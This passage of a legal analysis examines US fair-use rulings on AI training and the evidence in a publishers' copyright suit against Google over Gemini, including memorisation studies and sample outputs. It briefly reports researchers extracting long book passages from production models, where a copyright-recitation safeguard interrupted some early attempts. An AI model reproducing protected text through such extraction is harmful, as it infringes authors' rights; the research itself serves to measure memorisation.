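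On 8 July Chhabria made the authors wait to appeal because he wanted the issue to reach the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. One of those cases could be the publishers' Meta suit, in which Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, Turow and his company are also plaintiffs. A New York judge sent that suit to California in October, and Chhabria ruled on 22 October that it was related to *Kadrey*, which normally means that the same judge hears both. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) also reports that he has set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027. The Ninth Circuit may therefore not rule on Meta's training for a long time.

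The publishers can now try to give Chhabria the evidence he found missing in 2025. If they succeed, he could rule differently on the same company's models without contradicting his first decision.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: looking past the training step

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided a case about a much simpler system than Gemini. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence built a rival search engine. A lawyer could type a question in ordinary English, and the program would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which copyright does not protect. The program generated no text of its own.

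Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to prepare about 25,000 memos that would teach the program which passages answered which questions. Each memo had a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's staff turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. For the "great" answers, they most often used the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared 2,830 of the questions with the headnotes and the original opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying in 2,243 of them. In February 2025 he ruled that this copying was infringement and not fair use.

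On appeal, Ross made an argument very close to Google's, that it had never shown anyone a headnote and its users saw only public court opinions. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion of 29 September 2026, accepted that training was an intermediate step and "arguably" a slightly different use. But in considering the training's purpose, she noted that Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. She concluded that the use was "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

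Ross also relied on the Google Books ruling. Montgomery-Reeves found that case different because Google's search tool could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. Ross had advertised its service as an alternative at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. She also rejected a comparison with cases in which software companies copied code because they had no other way to reach the parts copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and she wrote that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

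The second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual, but the third and fourth did not. On the third, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or roughly 22,000. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had not needed to take any. On the fourth, Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw.

Google could have trouble showing that it needed to copy the books and didn't just find it easier. It can use the plaintiffs' own evidence about public domain books to argue that it needed modern ones. But the software companies copied protected code to reach material that copyright did not protect. If Google wanted the books for the quality of their prose, it needed the protected material itself.

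The Third Circuit's opinion also contains much that Google can use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed two further differences between Ross's case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

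These differences affect the Gemini plaintiffs unevenly. Hachette would do better than Thomson Reuters on the second factor, because the N.K. Jemisin fantasy novel it publishes is far more creative than a headnote, but Gemini competes much less directly with a single novel than Ross did with Westlaw. Elsevier's position is closer to that of Thomson Reuters. It sells access to a large database of factual writing, and a researcher might ask Gemini a question instead of searching that database. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on the headnotes, much as some journal publishers now build AI tools from their articles.

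Lawyers disagree about how much the decision will matter. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the authors' group Authors Alliance, says the court harmed fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger criticism has little bearing on novels or textbooks, whose writers have many ways to say what they mean.

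In April 2026, the same appeals court had found that UpCodes, an online service, probably made fair use of technical standards when it published them, because they had become part of building law. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, UpCodes was telling people what the law was, and the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over the market. Ross relied heavily on that decision and still lost. The two results suggest that the court cares more about the final product's purpose and whether it displaces the original than about whether a computer was involved.

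### How *Warhol* changed the first factor

In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made 15 more works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of these on a cover, but Goldsmith received nothing.

The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed a picture of a vulnerable young man into a comment on fame. Several lower courts had accepted similar arguments, treating almost any new meaning or message as transformative. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation, seven to two. The majority examined the specific use Goldsmith had complained about, licensing the image to a magazine. Her photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits that magazines could use to illustrate stories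 about Prince, and the foundation was charging for its version. The foundation therefore needed a good reason for copying her photograph in particular, and the majority found that it had none.

After *Warhol*, a judge has to ask whether the new purpose is different enough to outweigh a commercial motive. Google therefore cannot win the first factor simply by showing that training does something new.

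Much depends on how a judge describes the purpose of the copying. Google's purpose has little in common with a thriller reader's if it copied *Presumed Innocent* to measure patterns in language, but the two overlap if it copied the book to sell a service that writes thrillers on request. Judges Alsup and Chhabria considered *Warhol* and still found training highly transformative, partly because language models do many things besides write stories. The Third Circuit looked to the product in *Ross*, but that product had only one use.

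The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued for the broader reading in an October brief supporting the plaintiffs in the New York litigation against OpenAI. It said *Warhol* had "significantly undermined" the older fair use decisions that AI companies cite. That is too strong for the most important of them, the Google Books decision. The *Warhol* majority quoted that decision when explaining how a shared purpose can lead to substitution, and did not suggest that it was wrong.

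### *Hachette v. Internet Archive*

The Second Circuit applied *Warhol* to digital books on 4 September 2024. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and John Wiley had sued the Internet Archive, a non-profit online library, over 127 titles. The Archive scanned printed books and lent the scans to anyone with a free account. It normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries held in print, but it dropped this limit for several weeks in spring 2020.

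The Archive said its lending was transformative because it used technology to make libraries more efficient. The court disagreed because the Archive had added no commentary, criticism or information about the books, and readers borrowed its scans for the same reason they buy ebooks or borrow ones that libraries have paid for. The judges said that if changing a book's format were enough to make a use transformative, authors would lose much of their right to control new versions of their work. They accepted that the Archive was not acting commercially but still rejected its fair use defense.

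The publishers did not have to produce figures showing lost sales. The Archive offered expert evidence that its lending had done no harm, but the court found it unpersuasive and considered it obvious that free copies of whole books would compete with paid ones.

Hachette won its case against the Internet Archive, so the Gemini plaintiffs want to build on it. The decision helps them most where Gemini gives a reader the text of a book or something very close to it. It helps less against training itself, because training does not deliver complete books to people as the Archive did. The court also treated the Google Books ruling as good law, contrasting a tool that provides information about books with one that supplies the books.

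A New York judge might still be less willing than Alsup to accept that scanning a purchased book merely changes its format. The Second Circuit refused to excuse the Archive's scans of printed books even though the Archive or its partners owned the originals. Anthropic could distinguish its case by pointing out that it didn't lend its scans to anyone.

### What follows if New York law governs

The Second Circuit has not decided whether training a generative model is fair use, but Judge Preska can draw on its older cases as well as the Google Books and Internet Archive decisions. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites two older cases that resemble parts of the Gemini dispute.

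In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at the oil company photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal and filed them for later use. The court held that this was not fair use. He mainly wanted his own convenient copies, which was much the same reason people subscribed to the journal or ordered extra copies. Elsevier could use the case against any store of articles that Google's staff could consult, but it would be weaker against a training file that nobody read.

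In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a service recorded television broadcasts around the clock and let clients search for a word and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found this somewhat transformative because it helped people find what they needed in a vast amount of material. But TVEyes also let clients watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox without paying Fox, so it lost. Similarly, Google could persuade a court that learning statistical patterns from books is a new purpose and still lose if Gemini satisfies the demand for the books.

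The New York rulings give the plaintiffs better arguments about purpose than the California rulings do, but they also include the 2015 decision that Google's scanning of whole books was fair use. A judge who thought training mainly extracts information about language would start from that decision, while one who thought it mainly enables Google to sell text would start from *Internet Archive* and *TVEyes*.

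Judge Preska may soon have more direct guidance, because Judge Stein has been asked to decide fair use without a trial in the New York litigation against OpenAI. The technology industry group CCIA, in *AI and Copyrights* (2026), described those cases in November as the most important current opportunity to settle the issue. An appeal from Stein's decision would go to the Second Circuit, whose ruling would bind Preska.

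If the Gemini suit moves to California, *Warhol* will still apply, but the Second Circuit's decisions will no longer be binding. The judge will still be free not to follow *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because each is the opinion of a single trial judge.

### The Copyright Office's report

In a 2025 report issued a month before the California rulings, the US Copyright Office placed different kinds of training on a scale from more to less likely to be fair use. In its view, a developer has a good case when training a model for research or for a task that does not compete with the originals, and a poor one when training it to produce work much like the originals for the same audience. The Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative to some degree.

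The Copyright Office rejected two of the arguments that Google and its allies make. To the argument that training is "non-expressive", the Office answered that language models learn how writers choose and arrange words, sentences and paragraphs, which is what copyright protects. The second argument compares a model to a student. The Office replied that students have no general right to copy whole books to learn from them, and that people remember what they read imperfectly, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and can analyse them almost instantly.

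The Office took a position between Alsup's and Chhabria's on pirated material, saying that knowingly using it should weigh against fair use but not decide the question by itself. It concluded that a developer exceeds the established limits of fair use when it makes commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce expressive content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. The Gemini plaintiffs accuse Google of almost exactly this conduct, though the Office was not describing Google.

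The report has persuasive value at most, so Judge Preska can adopt its reasoning only if she finds it convincing. The Office can advise Congress and the public, but Congress left it to judges to apply fair use to particular disputes, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a federal statute means. The plaintiffs will probably be helped more by the Office's detailed answers to the student comparison than by its official standing.

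### What the rulings mean for the first three counts

The first count concerns works that Google allegedly took from Google Books and its other limited-use services. *Kadrey* helps Google because a court following Chhabria's approach would treat each copy as the first step of training and judge it by that purpose. *Bartz* helps the plaintiffs if they can show that Google kept the books as a standing resource, as Anthropic did. The plaintiffs attribute to Gemini's lead engineer a remark about not doing deals for data Google already had. The remark suggests that Google kept such a resource but does not prove it.

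Even then, the comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. Alsup objected to Anthropic's library of pirated books, while Google got its files from publishers and made its scans from library books. But he approved Anthropic's own scans partly because Anthropic had bought the printed books, and Google bought neither the library books nor the publishers' files. A judge would have to decide whether files that Google held lawfully, for a limited purpose, are more like the purchased books or the pirated ones.

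In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the Second Circuit considered critics who had published parts of a self-improvement company's confidential course manual. A former participant had given them the manual despite promising to keep it secret. The court said that how the critics obtained the manual could weigh against them, but still found their criticism was probably fair use. By analogy, any breach of the publishers' terms would weigh against Google without deciding the claim. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court has since questioned whether bad faith matters to fair use at all. The Third Circuit left that question open in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, but found that, to the extent good faith still matters, attempts by Ross Intelligence's staff to get around Westlaw's access rules weighed against the company.

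The second count concerns scraped web pages that allegedly included pirated books. *Bartz* could hurt Google most here, because Alsup doubted that training could ever excuse taking pirated copies of books that were on sale. But Google, unlike Anthropic, seems to have picked up pirated text as part of a general archive of the web. *Kadrey* helps Google because Meta deliberately took books from pirate libraries and still won. Under Chhabria's reasoning, accidental copying should be easier to excuse than that. The appeal that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs want would test this point, so it could affect the second count if the Gemini suit moves to California.

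Neither *Ross* nor *Internet Archive* offers much guidance on the second count, since neither involved pirated sources. A judge who followed the Copyright Office's approach would probably ask what Google knew about the sites in its archive.

Google has the initial advantage on the third count, which covers copying during development and training. The two judges who have ruled on training language models with books both found it highly transformative and accepted the copying of entire works. The plaintiffs can cite *Ross*, in which the Third Circuit looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product. But they would have to persuade Judge Preska that the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot is close enough to that of a novel, a textbook or a journal article for that reasoning to apply.

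The answer on fair use may differ by plaintiff. Elsevier and Cengage can point to specific tasks that both their products and Gemini perform, such as answering a research question or helping a student revise economics. Overlap is harder to show for Hachette and Turow, because their readers mostly want a story, while Gemini also writes code and translates emails. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, all of them have long passages of output that they say Gemini produced from their books.

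## What Gemini's copied and summarised passages prove

None of the four counts alleges that Gemini's output itself infringes copyright. The plaintiffs devote about a dozen pages to that output to support their claims that Google trained Gemini on their books and that Gemini takes sales from them.

Proving that Google trained a model on a text takes different evidence from proving that the model's output costs publishers sales. A long exact match can show training even if no ordinary user would ever ask for the passage. A good summary can cost a publisher a sale, but the model may have picked up the plot from reviews.

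The plaintiffs do not explain why they left out a claim over the outputs, but such a claim would have been harder to bring for a whole class. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that the amount a model retains varies greatly from book to book. They also argued that a developer is more clearly responsible for an infringing output if a simple prompt produces it than if somebody, such as a plaintiff's lawyer, has to work hard to get it.

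### The six examples

| Book | What the plaintiffs asked for | What they say Gemini produced |
|---|---|---|
| N. Gregory Mankiw, *Principles of Economics* | A brief table of contents for an economics textbook, then a section on the "circular-flow diagram" | Nearly the same chapter list, then nearly the same section |
| Lemony Snicket, *"Who Could That Be at This Hour?"* | The book, from the beginning | Nearly the same first three sentences, then a different version of the story |
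| Scott Turow, *Innocent* | An extended summary "so that I do not have to buy the book" | A 2,000-word account of the plot, characters and ending |
| Peter Brown, *The Wild Robot* | A children's story "inspired by" the book | A 20-chapter imitation of nearly 8,500 words |
| Scott Turow, *Presumed Innocent* | A sequel | A story of nearly 23,000 words |
| James Stewart, *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* | A detailed study guide to chapter 5 | A guide that follows Stewart's topics, order and methods |

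Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs give the wording of every prompt except the one for the sequel. They do not say which version of Gemini produced these six outputs, how many attempts each one took, or whether Gemini searched the web before answering. The web search matters because text taken from a live web page would not be evidence of training. Google may be able to check, since the plaintiffs say it keeps Gemini's outputs.

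The plaintiffs show no output based on any of Elsevier's five sample articles. They say Gemini puts invented data in its imitation articles. That data could mislead a doctor, but it suggests that the model had not retained the originals in any detail.

### What the exact matches show

The Mankiw example is the plaintiffs' best evidence of copying. Their first prompt named neither Mankiw nor his book, but Gemini still produced his chapter titles in his order. That list proves little by itself, because bookshops and university courses often publish a textbook's table of contents. Gemini's version of the section on the circular-flow diagram, a simple picture of how money and goods move between households and firms, is much stronger evidence. The prompt supplied only the section's title, and the excerpt that the plaintiffs print matches Mankiw's text for up to 87 words in a row.

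*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as proof of memorisation. Memorisation means that a model has retained training text closely enough to reproduce it. A shorter match may be a coincidence, since a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in many books. The prompt may also have revealed the words.

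A longer match is less likely to be a coincidence, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a model gave each of Mankiw's 87 words a 90% chance of coming next, which would be very high for ordinary prose. It would still produce the whole passage only about once in 10,000 attempts (0.9⁸⁷ ≈ 0.0001). Unless Gemini fetched the passage from the web as it answered, the model had almost certainly memorised it.

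The match does not show where Google got the passage. Mankiw's textbook has gone through many editions, and teachers or students may have posted the section online. Cooper and colleagues showed in their 2025 experiments how such a match can mislead. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could reproduce parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those parts were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model could have learned from other sources.

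Mankiw's explanation of the diagram is his own writing, so a copy from a student's website would still be a copy of protected text. Such a copy could help the plaintiffs with their second and third counts, which cover web scraping and training. For the first count, the plaintiffs must also show that Google took works from Google Books or its other limited-use services.

The Snicket example is weaker. Its longest identical run is 31 words, just short of the usual standard. The sentences are distinctive enough to make coincidence unlikely, but they open the novel, and reviewers and online samples often reproduce a book's opening. Gemini then replaced Snicket's Hemlock Tearoom with a different tea shop. It kept the names of the characters and the town, but a model could also have learned those from reviews or fan sites.

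The other four examples are even weaker evidence of what Gemini was trained on. Turow's lawyers quote no long exact match from either novel, and anyone can learn the plots from reviews. *Presumed Innocent* and *The Wild Robot* have also been adapted for the screen, so people describe their characters and events in more places. Stewart's section titles probably appear on course pages.

### How much of a whole book models retain

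In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how much of a book they could recover from four commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a few opening words and asked it to continue the book exactly. If the first answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that were almost identical to the book and in the right order.

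Researchers recovered 76.8% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. The longest passage from Gemini was 9,070 words. The Gemini run took 171 requests to continue the text and cost $2.44.

Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The longest passage they got from Gemini was 571 words for *The Hobbit* and 138 for *A Game of Thrones*. None of the models could continue *The Duchess War* by Courtney Milan, the romance writer who has defended a right to learn from books. As the researchers expected, they also failed to recover text from a novel that came out after the models' training, which makes it less likely that the passages they did recover were just good guesses.

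A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The researchers recovered only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok, but that came to about 3,700 words.

The experiment is better evidence of what Gemini 2.5 Pro had retained than of what users normally receive. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. They adjusted Gemini's settings to extract as much of *Harry Potter* as possible, and the amount varied considerably with those settings. In early trials, Google's safeguard against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some answers. The tests included none of the plaintiffs' 17 sample works and ended two months before Google released Gemini 3.

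Even so, the *Harry Potter* result makes it hard for Google to argue that its models learn only general patterns of language. It also weakens any comparison with the Google Books search tool, from which the authors' researchers recovered less than 16% of a book, mostly in scattered fragments.

The 2025 study helps explain why such evidence is so uneven. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, including one from Google's Gemma family. They moved through each book in small steps, gave each model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

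Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, and about half of *The Alchemist*. The researchers could make it generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the novel's first few words.

The same model had retained less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. That is consistent with the record in his case, where experts could not get more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. But when the researchers used longer prompts, they found that the model had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, another plaintiff. This shows that a model can retain much more of a book than it readily outputs. It does not contradict the experts' 50-word limit, because the researchers tested passages of about 37 words.

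The Gemini plaintiffs therefore cannot rely on evidence about one book to prove claims about another. A result for *Harry Potter*, one of the most quoted novels in the world, may not hold for the barbering manual on Cengage's list. The plaintiffs would need to run similar tests on their own titles, ideally with Google's help during discovery.

Memorisation could also affect what the plaintiffs can ask a court to destroy. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model may itself be a copy of a book if it has memorised a substantial part of it, although fair use could still protect the developer. A German court accepted a similar argument in a case against OpenAI, and Ahmed and colleagues described the case as under appeal in early 2026. The argument is strongest when a company distributes the model itself, as Meta does with Llama. Google mostly runs Gemini on its own computers, so it can argue that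 it never distributes any copy inside the model.

### Gemini's statement about *The Fifth Season*

The plaintiffs also rely on Gemini's output about its own training. After it produced details and quotations from N.K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season*, they got it to generate a statement that the information came "directly from my internal training data". In Gemini 3's "Thinking" mode, which displays text about how the model reached its answer, they found a statement that the data included "the full text or sufficient extracts" of the novel.

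This is weak evidence because a language model has no list of its training files. It generates likely text in response to a question about its training, as it does for any other question. The plaintiffs do not quote the question they asked, but Gemini's answer began with "Yes", so the question may have suggested the answer. The "Thinking" text has the same weakness because it is also generated text, not a log of the files Google used.

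The words "or sufficient extracts" further weaken the statement, because it would be true even if Google had trained Gemini only on a few reviews with long quotations. The plaintiffs could make a better case by publishing the quotations from Jemisin's novel that Gemini produced, so that others could measure them against the 37-word standard.

They could also test whether Gemini's answer is evidence of memorisation by asking the same question about novels published after its training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that any claim of memorisation needs a comparison of this kind. Their simplest example is a prompt that asks a model to repeat a sentence. Models can repeat new sentences as well as ones from their training data, so success doesn't show that the model was trained on the sentence.

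The researchers, two of whom work at Google, also tested a model called OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, where they knew which pages were in its training data. For very short passages of 10 tokens, the model produced exact continuations of unseen pages about a quarter as often as of pages from its training data. Someone who tested only the training pages would have mistaken some correct guesses for memorised text. The Gemini plaintiffs report no comparison with unseen novels, so nobody can tell whether Gemini would have answered "Yes" about unseen novels too.

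Gemini's assessment of its *Wild Robot* imitation has a similar problem. When the plaintiffs asked for a review, Gemini wrote that publishing the story "would likely constitute copyright infringement", but a chatbot's legal opinion carries no authority. The parallels it listed are more useful because a judge or jury can check them against both texts. For example, the original robot is ROZZUM unit 7134, and Gemini's is Unit 734.

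### When a summary or sequel takes protected expression

The plaintiffs still need to show that the outputs use protected expression, because sales lost to unprotected facts and ideas generally do not count as market harm. Any novelist may write about a judge accused of murdering his wife, as Turow did in *Innocent*. But Turow's particular sequence of events and developed characters can be protected, even when someone else describes them in new words.

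Judge Sidney Stein considered where to draw this line in October 2025, in the authors' class action against OpenAI in New York. Unlike the Gemini plaintiffs, those authors claim that a chatbot's outputs infringe, and OpenAI asked him to dismiss that claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI compared ChatGPT's book summaries to summaries of news articles, which Stein had earlier found not substantially similar to the originals.

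Stein let the claim continue. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, which sets aside anything copyright does not protect and compares what remains. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) notes that he would have reached the same result under the simpler "ordinary observer" test.

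He found that a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* could be substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the book's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* adds that he reached the same conclusion about outlines for possible sequels. The Gemini plaintiffs appear to have drafted their complaint with this ruling in mind, as they write that Gemini's summary of *Innocent* "parrots the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

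The Second Circuit had taken a similar view in 1993, when it ruled against the publisher of a guidebook that retold episodes of the TV series *Twin Peaks* in detail. Gemini's 2,000-word summary of *Innocent* is detailed enough for Turow to make the same argument. It covers the murder, the affair, the main characters and how the chapters alternate between "Now" and "Then". A publisher's short description of the premise would be much easier to defend.

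However, Stein decided only that a jury could find the outputs similar, and he left fair use for later. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that OpenAI can challenge the claim again before trial. Judge Preska does not have to follow his ruling. His reasoning also suits novels better than journal articles or textbooks, because a summary of a novel repeats events the novelist invented, while a summary of an article on liver tumours may convey mostly facts.

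Sequels raise a separate question because the copyright owner has the exclusive right to make adaptations. In 2010 the Second Circuit agreed that J.D. Salinger would probably win his case over an unauthorised novel about an elderly Holden Caulfield, although it sent the order blocking publication back for reconsideration. Gemini's sequel uses Rusty Sabich, Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto in Turow's fictional Kindle County. If someone published it without permission, Turow would have a strong claim against them.

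The *Wild Robot* story changes the names but follows the original closely. In both, a robot accidentally kills a family of geese, raises the surviving gosling and shelters animals in its lodge during a harsh winter. These events are much more specific than the idea of a robot living in the wild, so changing the names would not necessarily make the imitation lawful.

The Stewart guide is harder to assess because the plaintiffs quote only a few phrases from it. Copyright does not protect calculus, and any guide to a chapter has to cover the topics in that chapter. Cengage would have a stronger case if it could show that Gemini had copied Stewart's explanations or worked examples, because titles and the usual order of topics would not be enough.

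### Would people use the output instead of the book?

Cooper warns against treating memorisation as proof of market substitution, in which a reader uses an output instead of the original. For that to happen, the output must be complete enough to replace the book and reasonably easy to get. He says current and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about research that, in his view, confuses these points. In the study he criticises, the supposedly recovered books were scattered fragments that a reader could put in order only with a copy of the original.

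The Mankiw passage is excellent evidence of memorisation, but a student who wanted to use Gemini instead of the textbook would have to request it section by section and check that Gemini had not changed anything. The *Harry Potter* experiment produced far more text, but someone who wanted to read the novel would probably not choose a version with almost a quarter of it missing or altered.

The *Innocent* summary has the opposite strengths. Plenty of people ask chatbots for summaries, although the words about not having to buy the book look as if a lawyer wrote them. A student with an essay due might well read a 2,000-word summary instead of buying the novel, but someone who wants the suspense of a Turow thriller is unlikely to do the same. Even in the student's case, the plaintiffs would have to show that Gemini caused the lost sale, because the student might otherwise have used a free summary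 online.

The request for a calculus study guide is probably the most ordinary of the six prompts. A student who gets a free guide from Gemini has less reason to buy Cengage's supplementary material. That would hurt Cengage more directly than Gemini's sequel to *Presumed Innocent* is likely to hurt Turow. A reader who wants more of Rusty Sabich can buy *Innocent*, Turow's own sequel.

The plaintiffs offer no figures for how often people make any of these requests or what they do afterwards. Google's records of Gemini conversations could help establish how often people make them. Establishing what people do afterwards would require sales data or surveys of readers, and a few outputs that the plaintiffs requested themselves are no substitute.

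## Whether AI-written books and imitated styles are a harm the law counts

The plaintiffs' broadest claim about harm is market dilution. They argue that Gemini lets people produce new books so cheaply that human authors lose sales to the number of competing books. If a court accepts this theory, an AI-written thriller could count against Google even if it borrows nothing from Turow's plots or characters.

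### The seaside mystery and the Watkins Glen guide

In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2026), the plaintiffs say Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for $0.39. At that rate, one person could produce 72 a day for about $28. But 100 pages is closer to a novella than to a full-length thriller, and the plaintiffs don't quote the story, so nobody can yet judge whether mystery readers would pay for it.

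Their other main example is a travel guide. Becky Lomax writes about national parks for Hachette's Moon series, and her guide to Glacier National Park is one of the 17 sample works. She has never written a Moon guide to Watkins Glen, a state park in New York. The plaintiffs asked Gemini for a "Lomax/Moon-inspired introduction" to such a guide, and it produced a page or so about the gorge, its 19 waterfalls and how to avoid the tour buses. The plaintiffs say the text captures Lomax's "local insider voice" and would compete with any guide to the park that she and Hachette might publish.

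This example has a legal weakness, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied work. A visitor to Watkins Glen has no use for a guide to a park in Montana, so the introduction Gemini wrote is unlikely to reduce Hachette's sales of the Glacier book. Nobody could have copied a Lomax guide to Watkins Glen that is still to be written. Asking for a guide to Glacier would have made the plaintiffs' point better.

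The plaintiffs also quote people who boast of writing with Gemini, including one who wrote, "I wrote a complete novel with Google's new Gemini 2". These posts show that people use Gemini to write books, but not that anyone bought the books. The plaintiffs add that two authors accidentally left instructions to an AI tool in their published text. One had asked the tool to rewrite passages "to align more with" the work of a named writer. The other had published 171 books in seven years, a period that began well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The plaintiffs do not say that either author used Gemini.

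### Why style and genre are a problem for the plaintiffs

Copyright does not protect a style or a genre. A travel writer could study Lomax's books and write a Watkins Glen guide in the same friendly, practical tone, and neither Lomax nor Hachette would have a copyright claim. Google can argue that the same should be true if the writer uses Gemini.

The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the training copies, and that the guide is a consequence of that copying. Under Section 107, judges must consider the effect of "the use" on the market for the copyrighted work. The plaintiffs read "the use" as training, and its effects as including everything that training makes possible. Google's allies answer that a lost sale counts only if the competing book contains the author's protected expression.

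The statute does not specify which reading is correct. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a pop song, the Supreme Court said that the only harm relevant to the fourth factor is market substitution. The Court was distinguishing between a copy that people buy instead of the song and a parody that makes them not want the song. Both sides can use that rule because they disagree about whether a book that copies nothing from another can count as a substitute for it.

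### Judge Chhabria's case for dilution

In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California made the fullest judicial argument for dilution. He began with copyright's purpose, which is to give people a reason to create. He reasoned that if someone buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one by a human author, the human author has lost a sale, and "indirect substitution is still substitution".

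He accepted that one similar book would rarely do enough damage to matter. But a model can produce millions of them, and under *Campbell* a judge must ask whether widespread conduct of the same kind would substantially harm the market. In his view, a kind of harm that was too small to matter in earlier cases could therefore decide an AI case.

Meta relied on cases in which companies had lawfully copied software to make competing products. Chhabria answered that those products did not benefit from the creative expression the companies had copied, whereas a language model writes better because its developer trained it on well-written books. That benefit connects the lost sale to the copying. Without that connection, a dilution claim would amount to a right not to face competition.

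It also leads to a demanding test. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but developers have not trained them on copyrighted books. Suppose a novelist used to sell 1,000 copies of each book and now sells 800. If she would have sold 850 in competition with models trained only on older, public domain books, the copying accounts for 50 of her 200 lost sales.

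Chhabria faulted the *Kadrey* authors for leaving four questions unanswered. The Gemini plaintiffs have begun to answer some of them.

| What Chhabria wanted to know | What the Gemini plaintiffs offer so far |
|---|---|
| Can this model write books that would compete? | A sequel of nearly 23,000 words and the claim about the 100-page mystery |
| Do AI-written books compete in the markets for the plaintiffs' books? | Examples involving travel guides and mysteries |
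| How much do they reduce sales? | No sales figures |
| How much of the loss comes from training on protected books? | A Google document reporting weaker results with public domain books alone |

The missing sales figures could hurt the plaintiffs' case. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Meta released Llama 3, and the authors had no data to rebut this. They asked Chhabria to infer harm, as the Second Circuit had done when the Internet Archive lent out whole books. He refused because the Archive's free copies obviously competed with paid ones, while dilution depends on several uncertain steps. People would have to use Meta's model in particular to write books, and readers would have to buy those books instead of the authors'. Google has the burden of proving fair use, but if it produces evidence like Meta's, the plaintiffs will need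 figures of their own.

*Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, fairly describes the court as having "entertained" the dilution theory. Meta won anyway, so the theory did not determine the result, and other judges can treat this part of the opinion as commentary.

### Judge Alsup's schoolchildren

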